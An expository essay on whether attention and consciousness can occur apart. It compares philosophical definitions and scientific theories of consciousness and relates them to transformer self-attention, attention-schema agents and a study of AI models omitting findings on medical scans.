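Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about the experiments, because people mean different things by "attention". Wayne Wu, in *What is Attention?*, doubts that researchers can settle whether attention is the gatekeeper of consciousness while the term is so poorly defined. He defines attending to something as selecting it for action, a definition based on work by Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann in the 1980s.

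Wu begins with how psychologists study attention. In their experiments, the task defines what people should select, whether they are searching for a target, following a cue or tracking moving objects. If people select it and perform the task, the experimenter concludes that they attended to it. So selecting something for a task is sufficient for attending to it. Wu argues that it is also necessary, which is harder to accept because a sudden bang grabs attention before anyone has decided to do anything. He answers that people at least turn towards the sound, and he counts reflexes like this as actions, along with mental acts.

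A commenter on Wu's essay raised the case of a surgical patient who is paralysed but awake and attends helplessly to the pain. Wu replied that the pain drives her thoughts, which are mental actions. With "action" this broad, Wu's definition covers the difficult cases but becomes hard to test. It does not require attention to be conscious, and unlike Prinz's, it does not require working memory. Wu thinks people can track a single object without using working memory.

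Applying the three definitions to the same cases gives different verdicts.

| Did the person attend to it? | Prinz: available to working memory | Wu: selected for action | Smithies: accessible as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circle in GY's blind field | No | Arguably yes | No |
| The tilt of D. F.'s slot | Probably not | Yes | No |
| The hidden rectangles | No | Doubtful | No |
| Each item in Lamme's ring before the bar appeared | Yes | Not individually | Not fully |

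GY is an exception to the claim that attention is sufficient for consciousness on Wu's definition of attention, but not on Smithies's or Prinz's. If people did experience every item in Lamme's ring, they did so without attention on Smithies's definition, but with attention on Prinz's. People can therefore agree about what GY and Lamme's participants did and still reach different conclusions, because they define attention differently.

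Whether people attended to the rectangles is doubtful on Wu's definition, because they acted on the coloured disc and not on the rectangle around it. Mole thinks the experiment favours theories that tie attention to agency, including Wu's and his own. The experiment rules out two rival accounts, but it is not a clear example of anyone selecting a rectangle for action.

Some definitions of attention answer the question regardless of experimental results. In 1886 the philosopher F. H. Bradley described attention as a state in which something dominates consciousness, which makes unconscious attention impossible. Mack and Rock defined attention as the process that brings a stimulus to consciousness, so their conclusion that there is no conscious perception without attention follows from their definition.

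Everyday language does not show which definition is correct. Mole asked 16 women why a baby's cry wakes its mother when similar noises don't, and let them choose more than one description. Twelve accepted that the mother was conscious of the cry without attending to it, six that she was both conscious and attending, and one that she was attending without being conscious. De Brigard and Prinz then asked some of their friends a similar question with different options, and most chose the description that the mother could hear the cry but was not conscious of it. Both surveys were small and informal, but they suggest that people's answers depend heavily on how the options are worded.

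Montemayor and Haladjian maintain that attention and consciousness must dissociate however anyone defines them, which would mean the dispute is not merely verbal. One of their examples is Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows everything about colour vision but has never seen red. She can make responsible judgements about colour without knowing what other people feel when they see it. The example supports a distinction between knowledge and experience, but it does not show Mary attending to red without experiencing it, since she has no red thing in front of her. They also describe attention as access to contents without the "what it is like" of experience, a definition Smithies would reject.

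### What remains when the word "attention" is gone

Restating the views without the word "attention" can show where they really disagree. Prinz allows critics to do this with his theory, though he thinks it would be unhelpful. His claim then becomes that intermediate-level representations are conscious when and only when they are available to working memory. The hidden rectangles challenge only Prinz's claim that the process of becoming available is attention. Mole points out that they do not challenge the restated claim, because the brain does not represent edges made only of texture at Prinz's intermediate level.

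Much of the dispute over attention without consciousness disappears when it is restated in the same way. Nearly everyone accepts that the brain can give priority to information that a person does not experience, or can use an unseen object to direct processing to a place. Prinz calls the result orienting, Smithies calls it a substitute for attention, and Cohen and Koch call it attention. Two questions remain. The first is whether information in the working-memory system ever stays unconscious, as Soto and colleagues claim, and researchers can test this. The second is whether unconscious information can justify a belief. Measuring attention will not answer this question because it is about rationality.

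The dispute over consciousness without attention is about more than definitions. If everyone agreed to ask whether people experience things that they could not report, remember or reason about at the time, Prinz would say no, while Block, Smithies and Mole (2008) would say yes or leave room for it. They would still disagree about what it is like to be someone who misses the gorilla.

Mole argued in 2008 that experiments could not settle this disagreement as long as researchers inferred inattention from a lack of awareness, and awareness from what people knew. Independent measures of attention, such as the alpha rhythms discussed earlier, could solve the first problem but not the second. In *Is Attention Both Necessary and Sufficient for Consciousness?*, Kaldas (2019) proposes the fine detail at the centre of gaze as a possible case of consciousness without attention. By attention he means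 the strategies by which working memory organises thought, and he thinks people see far more of this detail than they can attend to. But he acknowledges a serious obstacle to confirming this, because people need the same kind of attention to report what they see.

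## Which kind of attention theories of consciousness require

Prinz, Mole and Smithies argue mostly from what attention is. Scientific theories of consciousness start from a mechanism in the brain, and the role of attention in that mechanism determines which dissociations each theory is compatible with. Mudrik (2025) describes a 2022 debate between proponents of four leading theories, including global workspace theory, recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory. These three give attention very different roles. Attention schema theory, which was not one of the four, ties awareness to attention more closely than these three do.

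### Global workspace theory

According to global workspace theory, specialised systems in the brain process most information without conscious experience. Information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long-range connections, densest in the parietal and prefrontal cortex, takes it up and broadcasts it to the systems for memory, planning, speech and movement. *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing* (Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues, 2006) used the theory to divide stimulus processing into three classes.

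| Class | Signal from the stimulus | Attention | Activity in the brain | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal | Too weak | Present or absent | Weak, and gone within a second or two | Impossible |
| Preconscious | Strong enough | Elsewhere | Strong, but confined to sensory and motor areas for a few hundred milliseconds | Impossible until attention arrives |
| Conscious | Strong enough | On the stimulus | Spreads to parietal and frontal areas and can continue at will | Possible |

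A subliminal stimulus can receive attention and stay unseen, as the hidden digits did in Naccache and colleagues' experiments. The theory is therefore compatible with attention without consciousness.

A preconscious stimulus needs amplification to become conscious. It first sends a wave of activity forwards through the visual system, and higher areas then send back signals that strengthen their own input. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) reviews simulations in which a weak wave dies out but a strong enough one makes this loop self-sustaining. Activity then spreads suddenly through the network, an event called ignition. In recordings from people, brain activity on seen and unseen trials diverges abruptly about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus.

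Suppose that the network ignites when a signal's strength exceeds 10 and that attention triples a signal's strength. A stimulus of strength 2 reaches only 6 with attention, so it is subliminal. A stimulus of strength 5 reaches 15 with attention but stays at 5 without it, so it is preconscious until the person attends to it. A stimulus of strength 12 would ignite the network without attention, and the table has no class for it.

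Dehaene and colleagues hold that conscious perception always needs both a strong signal and attentional amplification, which they say intense, sudden or emotional stimuli can trigger automatically, for example through the frontal eye fields. They call the amplification "top-down" because the signals run from higher areas to lower ones, even when a loud bang triggers them, whereas Koch and Tsuchiya use "top-down" for voluntary attention. Even if Koch and Tsuchiya are right that people can see a face without voluntary attention, workspace theory could still be true, because the face might have triggered amplification automatically.

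Whether a content could be broadcast without attention depends on what counts as attention. In the simulations, a strong signal amplifies its own input through a loop, and nothing outside the loop has to select it. Mashour and colleagues add that the network can also ignite spontaneously in a resting person, without a stimulus or task. If attention is a separate process that chooses what enters the workspace, the model allows broadcast without it. If the loop itself counts as attention, broadcast involves attention by definition.

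### Access and the preconscious

The link between attention and broadcast matters because many workspace theorists think experience is nothing more than access. Dehaene and Lionel Naccache wrote in 2001 that the global availability of information is what people subjectively experience as a conscious state. According to Myers, the standard account treats attention as a filter that makes perceptual information available for global processing. Together, these claims imply that people experience only what has passed through the filter.

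A clear case of experience without attention would therefore refute one of the two claims, but it would not show which. Information might have reached the workspace without attention, in which case experience could still be the same as access. Or the person might have experienced something that never reached the workspace. Only the second possibility would support Block, who thinks people experience more than they access. Myers points out that Block's examples are contents that people could have accessed but did not, which is how Dehaene and colleagues define the preconscious.

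Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment on the attentional blink in which missed words and seen words produced almost the same response in visual areas for about the first 180 milliseconds. People nevertheless gave the missed words the lowest visibility rating, the same rating they gave when there was no word. Strong early activity is evidently not enough for people to report seeing a word. The experiment doesn't show whether a brief experience accompanied that activity, and Dehaene and colleagues say that science could not address this question when they wrote. They think the intuition that people experience more than they can report is an illusion that arises because people know they can attend to any part of a scene whenever they like.

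Mashour and colleagues cite experiments in which a cue as late as 900 milliseconds after a faint stimulus made people see it. The theory predicts this if the stimulus was held in a preconscious store. But someone who agrees with Block could say that people had a faint experience from the start and that the cue kept them from forgetting it. The result is good evidence that attention can change a report long after a stimulus has gone, but weaker evidence about when the experience began.

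### Recurrent processing theory

Victor Lamme accepts much of this sequence but thinks experience begins earlier. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), he explains that signals from a new image take about 10 milliseconds to pass through each level of the visual system and reach the whole brain within 100 to 150 milliseconds. This "feedforward sweep" is enough to activate neurons that respond to faces, but he thinks experience also requires recurrent processing, in which higher and lower visual areas exchange signals. When the exchange extends to frontal and parietal areas, the person can also report what she sees.

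On Lamme's theory, attention helps to determine which contents spread far enough to be reported, but local feedback is sufficient for experience. *Why visual attention and awareness are different* (2003), in which Lamme first set out the distinction at length, suggests that awareness shares more of its mechanisms with memory than with attention. The theory therefore predicts consciousness without attention, whereas workspace theorists have to find another explanation for apparent cases of it.

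Workspace theory and Lamme's recurrent processing theory explain the same finding differently. In an experiment that Lamme describes, people watched a stream of letters and reported white vowels. Squares made only of texture sometimes appeared around the letters. Half the people said afterwards that they had seen no squares, yet recordings showed that the squares had caused recurrent processing in their visual areas. Workspace theorists would call the squares preconscious. Lamme suggests that these people may have experienced the squares and then failed to remember or report them.

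Lamme supports this with a study of monkeys trained to report textured figures. When the experimenters included more trials without a figure, the monkeys became more cautious about reporting one, but recurrent signals still appeared on trials where they missed a figure. A strict criterion can therefore keep an animal from reporting a figure that its brain has successfully processed. This weakens the case against Lamme, though it doesn't show that the monkeys or the people experienced the figures they failed to report.

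Lamme does accept some denials of experience, such as those in blindsight and masking, because nothing the person does can make the information accessible. With inattention, the person could still access the information, so he thinks experience may be present. Dehaene and colleagues draw a similar distinction between subliminal and preconscious stimuli. The dispute is over whether preconscious stimuli are experienced. Both theories predict the same reports about them, so more such reports will not settle it.

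Attention without consciousness is a serious problem for Lamme's theory. The theory allows attention to act on a feedforward signal that never becomes recurrent, but attention often works through feedback. *Open and closed loops* describes a computational model in which feedback from higher areas boosts relevant information, and points out that this explains attention without explaining consciousness. So not every form of recurrent processing can be sufficient for experience, and Lamme needs to specify which form is.

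The hidden rectangles in Norman and colleagues' experiment could provide a test. Lamme thinks recurrent processing supports the kind of grouping needed to find their edges. Suppose recordings showed that the rectangles caused recurrent processing. Neither a cautious criterion nor forgetting could easily explain why people failed to detect them, because people performed at chance even when asked on every trial. But the stripes reversed so quickly that the visual system may have found the edges without sustained feedback.

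### Attention schema theory

In *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015), awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. By attention, Graziano and Webb mean the whole competition between signals that Desimone and Duncan described, whether a person's goals or a conspicuous stimulus decides the winner. They use the example of someone looking at an apple:

1. The apple's representation wins the competition and gains more influence over memory and behaviour.
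2. The brain also represents the person herself and the relationship of attention between her and the apple.
3. This representation leaves out neurons and competing signals. It depicts attention as a kind of mental possession of the apple, with no physical basis.
4. When the person describes her own state, she draws on this model and says that she is aware of the apple.

The model is useful because a system is easier to control with a simplified representation of how it works. Graziano and Webb compare it with the body schema, the brain's model of the body's position and shape. Someone whose arm is numb and out of sight can still move it, but has trouble moving it accurately or holding it still. Attention without awareness should likewise be possible but harder to control.

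The theory therefore predicts that attention can occur without consciousness, and that people control their attention less well when it does, which experimenters can test. Graziano and Webb think at least some studies have found this loss of control. Jiang and colleagues found that nude pictures attracted attention only when hidden. If that finding holds up, it would fit the theory, because people may be able to resist a distraction they are aware of. GY is harder for the theory to explain, since cues he did not see could direct his attention to a different place. Control without awareness can evidently be fairly good, though nobody has shown that GY's was as good as it would have been with awareness.

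A fair test must separate awareness from signal strength, because any weak signal might be harder to keep attention on. Experimenters could compare a hidden image with a faint visible one that attracts attention equally strongly, then ask people to keep their attention on the image's location or turn it away. If people did both equally well whether or not they were aware of the image, the result would undermine the theory's account of what awareness is for.

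Consciousness without attention would be less of a problem for the theory. The brain's model of attention can be wrong, just as a person can misjudge the position of her arm, so it might sometimes represent attention to something that has lost the competition for it. Occasional cases would be errors of this kind. If they were common, however, the model would be too inaccurate to be much help in controlling attention.

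Graziano and Webb try to explain why people conclude that they have a mysterious inner experience, and hold that nothing else needs explaining. Anyone who thinks phenomenal consciousness is more than a conclusion about oneself will accept at most that their theory explains reports of awareness.

### Integrated information theory

Proponents of integrated information theory start from supposed essential properties of experience and ask what kind of physical system could have them. Their central measure, Φ (phi), indicates how far the causal powers of a whole system exceed those of its parts. According to the theory, where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. A brain therefore contains a conscious core, called a complex, with a sharp boundary, and everything outside it is unconscious.

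Attention does not appear in this definition, and some supporters of the theory, including Koch, think attention and consciousness can each occur without the other. Lopez and Montemayor (2025), in *The Integrated Information Theory Needs Attention*, argue that the theory rules this out. Their argument has five steps:

1. The conscious complex has a boundary that separates it from the rest of the brain.
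2. The information at that boundary comes from areas with lower Φ.
3. Attention carries out the early processing in those areas and selects what gets through, like a valve.
4. Attention therefore shapes the size and contents of the complex, so consciousness depends on it.
5. Attention can also process information that never enters the complex, so it does not depend on consciousness.

If the argument works, integrated information theory implies what Cohen and colleagues believe, that attention is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient.

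The third step uses "attention" far more broadly than Koch does, since much early visual processing happens without voluntary attention. The fourth step also needs more support, because attention could normally shape what people experience without being necessary for experience. Lopez and Montemayor themselves quote a suggestion by Michael Pitts and colleagues that attention may determine the contents of the complex but not whether there is any experience at all.

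A second argument concerns dreams. A tiger in front of you has a definite posture and coat, while a dreamed tiger may be vague. Lopez and Montemayor doubt that a theory that counts only causes inside the complex can explain this difference, and they propose that outward attention builds details of the environment into waking experience. Even if this difference is real, signals from the eyes could account for much of it whether or not the person is paying attention. Lopez and Montemayor also deny that dreams are examples of experience without attention. They think a dreamer's attention turns inward and is probably more diffuse.

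In 2019, Andrew Haun and Giulio Tononi made what may be integrated information theory's first proposal about attention. As Lopez and Montemayor describe it, the proposal concerns someone looking at an empty expanse such as a clear sky. She can move her attention without moving her eyes, and the attended region seems highlighted. Haun and Tononi modeled this with a row of eight units, all switched off, and lowered the activation thresholds of the middle four. The causal relations involving those four mostly became more irreducible, which in the theory corresponds to a higher Φ, while the overall structure stayed much the same.

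The model suggests that the theory doesn't require attention for consciousness, because the row of units has a causal structure even when no unit gets a boost. Attention changes the quality of an experience, but under the theory's principles that experience could exist without attention.

Lopez and Montemayor worry that highlighting part of the sky would make the rest vanish. They argue that if attention raised Φ in one region above that of the other, only the first should remain conscious. But the theory's rule compares overlapping systems, such as a whole and its parts, not two neighbouring regions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the whole row has a Φ of 10, the attended units alone have 6 and the others have 2. The whole row, including both regions, is still the conscious complex. The unattended units would be excluded only if attention raised the Φ of the attended units above that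 of the whole row, say to 12 against 11.

Lopez and Montemayor's stronger objection is that the simulation includes only the boost. In a real brain, attention to one place also suppresses responses to others. A complete model would need to show that the whole system keeps the highest Φ when part of it is suppressed, or predict when people stop experiencing the unattended part.

Neither dissociation would refute the theory as its supporters usually state it. Experience without attention would support Koch's reading over Lopez and Montemayor's, and attention without experience could occur outside the complex.

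### Sorting cases by the amount of attention

Two proposals treat attention as a matter of degree rather than as present or absent. In the first, Pitts, Lutsyshyna and Hillyard (2018) expand the scheme of Dehaene and colleagues. According to Lopez, they place attention on a continuum from none to full, with a threshold of "minimal attention" somewhere along it. They classify experiments by how strong the stimulus is, how it appears, and what kind of attention the task demands. On their account, information passes a series of checkpoints on its way to more sophisticated forms of consciousness, and the amount of attention it receives helps determine whether it passes from the preconscious to phenomenal consciousness.

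Earlier experiments by Pitts show why such a scheme might help. People reported having seen shapes that were irrelevant to their task. The shapes produced a negative wave in the brain's electrical activity, which usually peaks at about 260 milliseconds, but not the later positive wave that many workspace theorists link to ignition. Mashour and colleagues say it is unresolved whether people truly saw the shapes or the shapes were only potentially visible. The expanded taxonomy allows a third answer, that a little attention made the shapes phenomenally conscious without giving them the full access that a task would require.

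Under this compromise, Lamme would have to accept that experience needs some attention, and workspace theorists would have to accept that experience can occur before full access. The compromise also faces the main problem with experiments on scene gist, which is that nobody has measured the minimum attention experience needs independently of what people report seeing.

Lopez proposes a different scale, the degree to which information is "enhanced". Information is enhanced when an organism can use it better than before, or better than competing information. For example, it might become more detailed or precise. Enhancement does not require stronger firing. A neuron that responds most to upward motion may fire less when a person attends to something moving downwards, and this drop can help signal the direction.

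Lopez then suggests two thresholds. Information has to reach the lower one, T−, to be experienced at all, and information that reaches the higher one, T+, is always experienced. Both thresholds depend on what else the brain is processing and on the person's general state. Masked stimuli and stimuli in GY's blind field receive attention but fail to reach T+. The faces and scenes in dual-task experiments reach at least T−, so people may experience them less fully than what they are concentrating on.

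The account is weakest for cases that fall between the thresholds. A masked disc and a face at the edge of the screen might both fall there, although people experience only the face. Lopez allows that stimulus strength and context influence the result, but a theory has to explain how if its thresholds are to predict such cases and not just describe them.

Some experiments also seem to show attention reducing experience. In motion-induced blindness, for example, the still object among the moving dots disappears more readily when people attend to it. Lopez replies that the benefits of attention can spread beyond its target, which she calls vicarious attention. For instance, attending to the still object might also strengthen the moving dots that suppress it. This is plausible, and experimenters could test it by measuring whether people become more sensitive to the moving dots just before the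 still object vanishes.

### What each theory requires

| Theory | Attention that consciousness requires | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Amplification, whether a goal or the stimulus triggers it | A person experiences something that received no amplification and never reached the workspace |
| Recurrent processing | None for experience, but some for report | The right kind of recurrent processing occurs without experience, and neither forgetting nor a strict criterion explains the denial |
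| Attention schema | Normally any kind that wins the competition, together with a model of it | People control attention equally well with and without awareness, when the signals are equally strong |
| Integrated information, as Koch reads it | None | An experience arises outside the complex with the highest Φ |
| Integrated information, as Lopez and Montemayor read it | Selection of what enters the complex | An experience occurs although no such selection has taken place |
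| Expanded taxonomy of Pitts and colleagues | A minimal amount | A person experiences something that received less than an independently measured minimum |
| Lopez's degrees of enhancement | Enough enhancement to reach T− | Information above T+ stays unconscious, or information below T− becomes conscious, with both thresholds measured independently |

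## Transformer self-attention compared with attention in the brain

Workspace theory and attention schema theory describe functions that a machine might also carry out. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, use an operation that engineers call attention, which raises the question of whether it does what these theories require. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced transformers for machine translation, according to *Infinite Time Turing Machines and their Applications* (2025).

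### Queries, keys and values

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, such as words, parts of words or patches of an image, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In self-attention, it multiplies each list by three matrices to produce three new lists, called the query, key and value. One token's query and another token's key determine how much of the second token's value the first receives. The network learns the matrices in training, so it can learn which parts of the input to draw on, as *Machine Learning* (2025) explains.

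The score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of the query and the key: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. For all the tokens at once,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently with a variance of 1, the dot product of the query and key has a variance of d, so dividing by √d keeps the scores from spreading out as d grows. Softmax gives a token with score z a weight of e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all the tokens.

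Suppose that a token draws on two others, whose values are the single numbers 60 and 10. If their scores are equal, each gets a weight of 0.5 and the output is 35. Adding ln 4 (about 1.39) to the first score multiplies its exponential by 4. The weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the output is

0.8 · 60 + 0.2 · 10 = 50

The normalization formula used earlier for a neuron with two stimuli, (a₁w₁c₁ + a₂w₂c₂) / (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + s), gives the same answer as self-attention when s is zero, with each product a · c in place of e^z and the weights w in place of the values. In the earlier example with attention on the preferred stimulus, the constant s of 0.1 alone lowered the neuron's response from 50 to 48. Lee and Maunsell's model is the most similar to self-attention because attention in their model also changes only the weights in an average.

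The missing constant, s, matters most when a token or stimulus has no competitors. A lone token always gets a weight of 1, because e^z / e^z is 1 whatever the score, so raising its score can't increase its weight. The neuron's response to a lone stimulus rose from 50 to 57 with attention only because s was above zero. Adding the same amount to every token's score also leaves the weights unchanged, so self-attention can favour one token over another but can't boost them all together.

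Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. If there are only two tokens and one scores 10 below the other, it still gets a weight of about 0.00005. Researchers can read that weight directly or set it to zero, which nobody can do with a person's residual attention. But there is no agreed way to tell whether a transformer experiences anything.

### Where the resemblance ends

The shared arithmetic describes one small step. The systems around it differ in several ways.

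| | Self-attention in a transformer | Attention in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Where selection happens | Separately for each token, in every head and layer | Among stimuli that compete for the same neurons |
| One content for the whole system | Nothing forces a choice | Workspace theory requires a choice for conscious contents |
| What sets the weights | The content of the tokens | Goals, cues and conspicuous stimuli |
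| Separate controller | None | Regions such as the frontal eye fields supply part of the signal |
| Effect of later events on earlier signals | None, in models with causal masking | A later cue or mask can change whether people see a stimulus |

Self-attention runs in many parallel copies, called heads, each with its own matrices. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes 1,024 sets of weights for every token. One head can give 99% of its weight to one token while another gives 99% to a different one, and the next stage receives both results. Each layer also adds its input to its output, so a token keeps its own representation even if the others give it almost no weight. In a monkey's visual cortex, by contrast, attending to one stimulus can weaken a neuron's signal about a neighbouring stimulus.

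Self-attention has no clear counterpart to the distinction between top-down and bottom-up attention, because the attention weights depend on content. An instruction to look for something red is a set of tokens that affects the weights in the same way as any other tokens. Experimenters can still change the instruction while keeping the picture the same, as they do with people.

Causal masking sets a token's attention weight on every later token to zero, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If a picture precedes a question, the question can change what later tokens draw from the picture, but not how the model represents the picture. In people, by contrast, attention alters the visual cortex's response to the stimulus itself.

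Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, accept that self-attention and attention in the brain use different mechanisms, but see a common principle in how both give some information more influence over later processing and behaviour. If attention is any prioritised processing, self-attention qualifies. Whether it qualifies is much less clear on Smithies's definition, which requires someone who can treat the information as a reason, or on Jennings's, which requires someone who controls the selection.

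### Whether a transformer has a bottleneck

Some of these differences matter little to workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that whether a workspace has dedicated neurons is largely irrelevant to the possibility of conscious processing in machines. A separate controller may not be essential either, since in workspace simulations a strong signal can amplify itself. The theory does require contents to compete for limited capacity and the winner to become available throughout the system.

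Softmax creates a kind of competition, because one token's weight can rise only if another's falls. But this happens separately in each head, so a token that gets little weight in one head can still get a lot in another. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, argue that on purely architectural grounds there is no real competition for a limited resource and no bottleneck that forces a selection. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) makes a similar case about mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks. These models have specialists, but no limited workspace that broadcasts selected content back to them.

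Transformers also differ from the brain in how they amplify signals. During a single pass through a transformer, signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones, so a later layer cannot strengthen an earlier response the way feedback does in the brain. This matters even more for Lamme's theory, which ties experience to such feedback. Dehaene and Naccache also count the lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference from the brain.

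They nevertheless conclude that the language model Claude approximates the functional architecture of a workspace. Successive layers can carry out a calculation in steps, so depth might play the role that time plays in the brain. Each token the model produces also becomes input for the next pass. To produce a token, the model must choose one item, which every later step can use. But later steps can also draw on the model's internal representations of earlier tokens, so information does not have to pass through that one token.

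Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, offer evidence of concept selection inside models that process both pictures and text. They measured how small changes in a model's internal states affected its final state, and used the results to translate the internal states into ranked lists of words. Which concepts ranked highly depended on the question. Altering a concept's internal representation could redirect the answer to a question that took several steps of reasoning, so the models were using the concepts. Concepts became readable early in training, but the models did not reliably select them according to the question until later.

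This is good evidence of access that depends on the task, but a system can select what is relevant without a tight limit on how much it can select. Huang and Wang do not claim that the models have experiences.

Dehaene and Naccache propose more direct tests. Researchers could raise an image's contrast gradually and check whether internal representations switch on abruptly, or ask a model to hold two concepts at once and look for interference. They also suggest showing an image at threshold to see whether responses fall into two groups across runs. A transformer generally produces the same internal state each time it processes the same input, so researchers would need to vary the image slightly, for example by adding random noise.

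Engineers can also build a bottleneck deliberately. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, gave simple artificial agents a workspace with four slots. Signs of information access collapsed when Phua removed all the slots, but removing only some had much less effect. The design partly explains the collapse, because the component that chooses actions reads from the workspace. New items went into the first empty slot without competing for entry. The workspace spread internal noise as well as useful information, which made the agents fragile. Phua says the agents are not conscious.

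Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, objects that researchers designed workspace theory for human brains, so applying it to language models involves contestable choices. The disagreement about bottlenecks supports this objection, since the answer depends on how strict a limit the theory requires. Self-attention alone is not a bottleneck, but a trained transformer may develop something that functions as one.

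### Artificial agents with a model of their own attention

A standard transformer also lacks a built-in model of its own attention, which attention schema theory requires for awareness. Several teams have added such models to artificial agents. In *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, Elamrani (2025) describes combining an attention schema with a global workspace as a major trend, though she thinks current systems are most likely not conscious in the human sense.

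In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024), Piefke, Doerig and colleagues tested whether an agent would learn to track its own attention. The agent had to follow a falling ball through random noise and catch it with a paddle. Its attention was a movable window that removed the noise inside it, so it worked as a spotlight rather than as self-attention. The agent also controlled a black square in a separate display, which it could use in any way.

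| Agent | Tracking reward (maximum 4) | Catching reward (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Free to use the extra square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square hard-wired to copy the attention window | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The square contained useful information about the window's position, though it did not copy it. A separate network located the window 60% of the time from the visible scene alone and 81% of the time with the square as well. The square helped most at intermediate noise levels, where the scene revealed less about the window's position.

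These results fit the theory's claim that a model of attention helps control attention. But Piefke and colleagues had removed the store of past frames that an earlier version of the agent used, so the square may have helped because it served as memory. The comparison does not show that a model of attention is better than other kinds of memory.

Farrell and colleagues trained networks with transformer attention to classify pictures, and trained some of them to also predict their own attention. Other networks then learned to tell the first networks' attention patterns from scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

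| Network whose attention was judged | Judge with a schema | Judge without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| With a schema | 81% | 71% |
| Without a schema | 55% | 53% |

The schema did not improve picture classification. Its largest effect was to make a network's attention easier for others to judge. In another experiment, two networks coloured in a picture together and received more reward when they avoided each other's pixels. Pairs with schemas received an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.76 for pairs without them. Farrell and colleagues adapted their design from *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023), which had also reported better coordination in preliminary experiments.

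However, the added parts also switched some attention scores off completely, besides predicting attention, and Farrell and colleagues gave the judges these altered patterns. Patterns with many zeros may simply be easier to tell from scrambled ones. A network that switched scores off without learning to predict its attention would make a better control.

*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) also builds an attention schema into transformers. Experiments like these can show whether a model of attention is useful, but they do not test whether it produces awareness, or even whether it leads a system to describe itself as aware, which is what Graziano and Webb set out to explain.

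### Models that leave out what they can report

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, June 2026) tested AI models for something that looks like inattentional blindness. Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung. Four models received each description with different instructions. They mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when asked to report all significant findings, but often left it out when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

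Shin also placed a yellow star or a faint disc on chest images, much as earlier researchers had hidden a gorilla in scans shown to radiologists. The models either counted pairs of ribs or described everything they could see. In the full descriptions, they mentioned the star in 79% to 96% of cases. The table shows how often they reported each item while counting ribs.

| Model | Dangerous finding during the nodule task | Star during rib counting |
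|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% |

Shin then gave 24 of the scan descriptions to three larger models. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding during the narrow tasks, although the comparison for the ordinary nodule request had only nine usable pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and in 96% even when the instructions forbade it.

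The omissions matter for safety because the models usually completed the nodule task well. Shin's remedy was a second model that checked each report for missing findings. It recovered every omission in a test of 24 cases but raised a false alert in 12% of matched cases with no dangerous finding.

Shin attributes the gap to reporting and does not think the models share the human attentional bottleneck. The instructions support this reading, because in the strictest condition the models were instructed to report only the nodule, and all four fully complied. A radiologist following the same instruction would also leave out a collapsed lung, even if she had clearly seen it.

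A single narrow question about the nodule almost eliminated mentions of the dangerous finding. As Shin added questions, the rate at which Claude Haiku mentioned it rose from 0% to 88%, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero. Load theory would predict more misses as the task grew, but Haiku missed fewer. Its answers also got longer, which suggests that the narrow request had limited what it wrote rather than what it could process.

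Shin also did not ask a model that had just counted ribs whether it had noticed anything else, and only compared separate answers under different instructions. Psychologists ask people this question after the gorilla experiment. A transformer can usually draw on the picture again while it remains in the input, so experimenters could remove the picture after the count and keep only the model's internal representations from the counting. A correct answer would then show that information about the star had reached the counting process.

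Even that would not show whether the model has experiences. Nobody doubts that a person who misses the gorilla has experiences, but a language model's full description of the star is no better evidence of experience than its omission of the star. Chandaria and colleagues point out that developers train these models to reproduce human conversation, so a model can produce the usual signs of a mental state whether or not it has that state.

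### What the human evidence allows

The experiments with hidden digits and rectangles suggest that people can attend to things without experiencing them. If so, an attention-like operation in a machine is only weak evidence that the machine is conscious. It is less well established that people can experience things without attending to them, but if they can, the lack of such an operation is only weak evidence that a machine is not conscious.

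According to Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, Patrick Butlin and colleagues treat each feature of this kind as shifting the probability that a system is conscious without settling the question. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of conscious systems and 50% of unconscious ones have something like attention. Someone who starts with a probability of 10% should raise it to about 13% if the feature is present and lower it to about 6% if it is absent. Finding attention would raise the probability to 100% if attention were sufficient for consciousness, and finding it absent would lower the probability to zero if attention were necessary.

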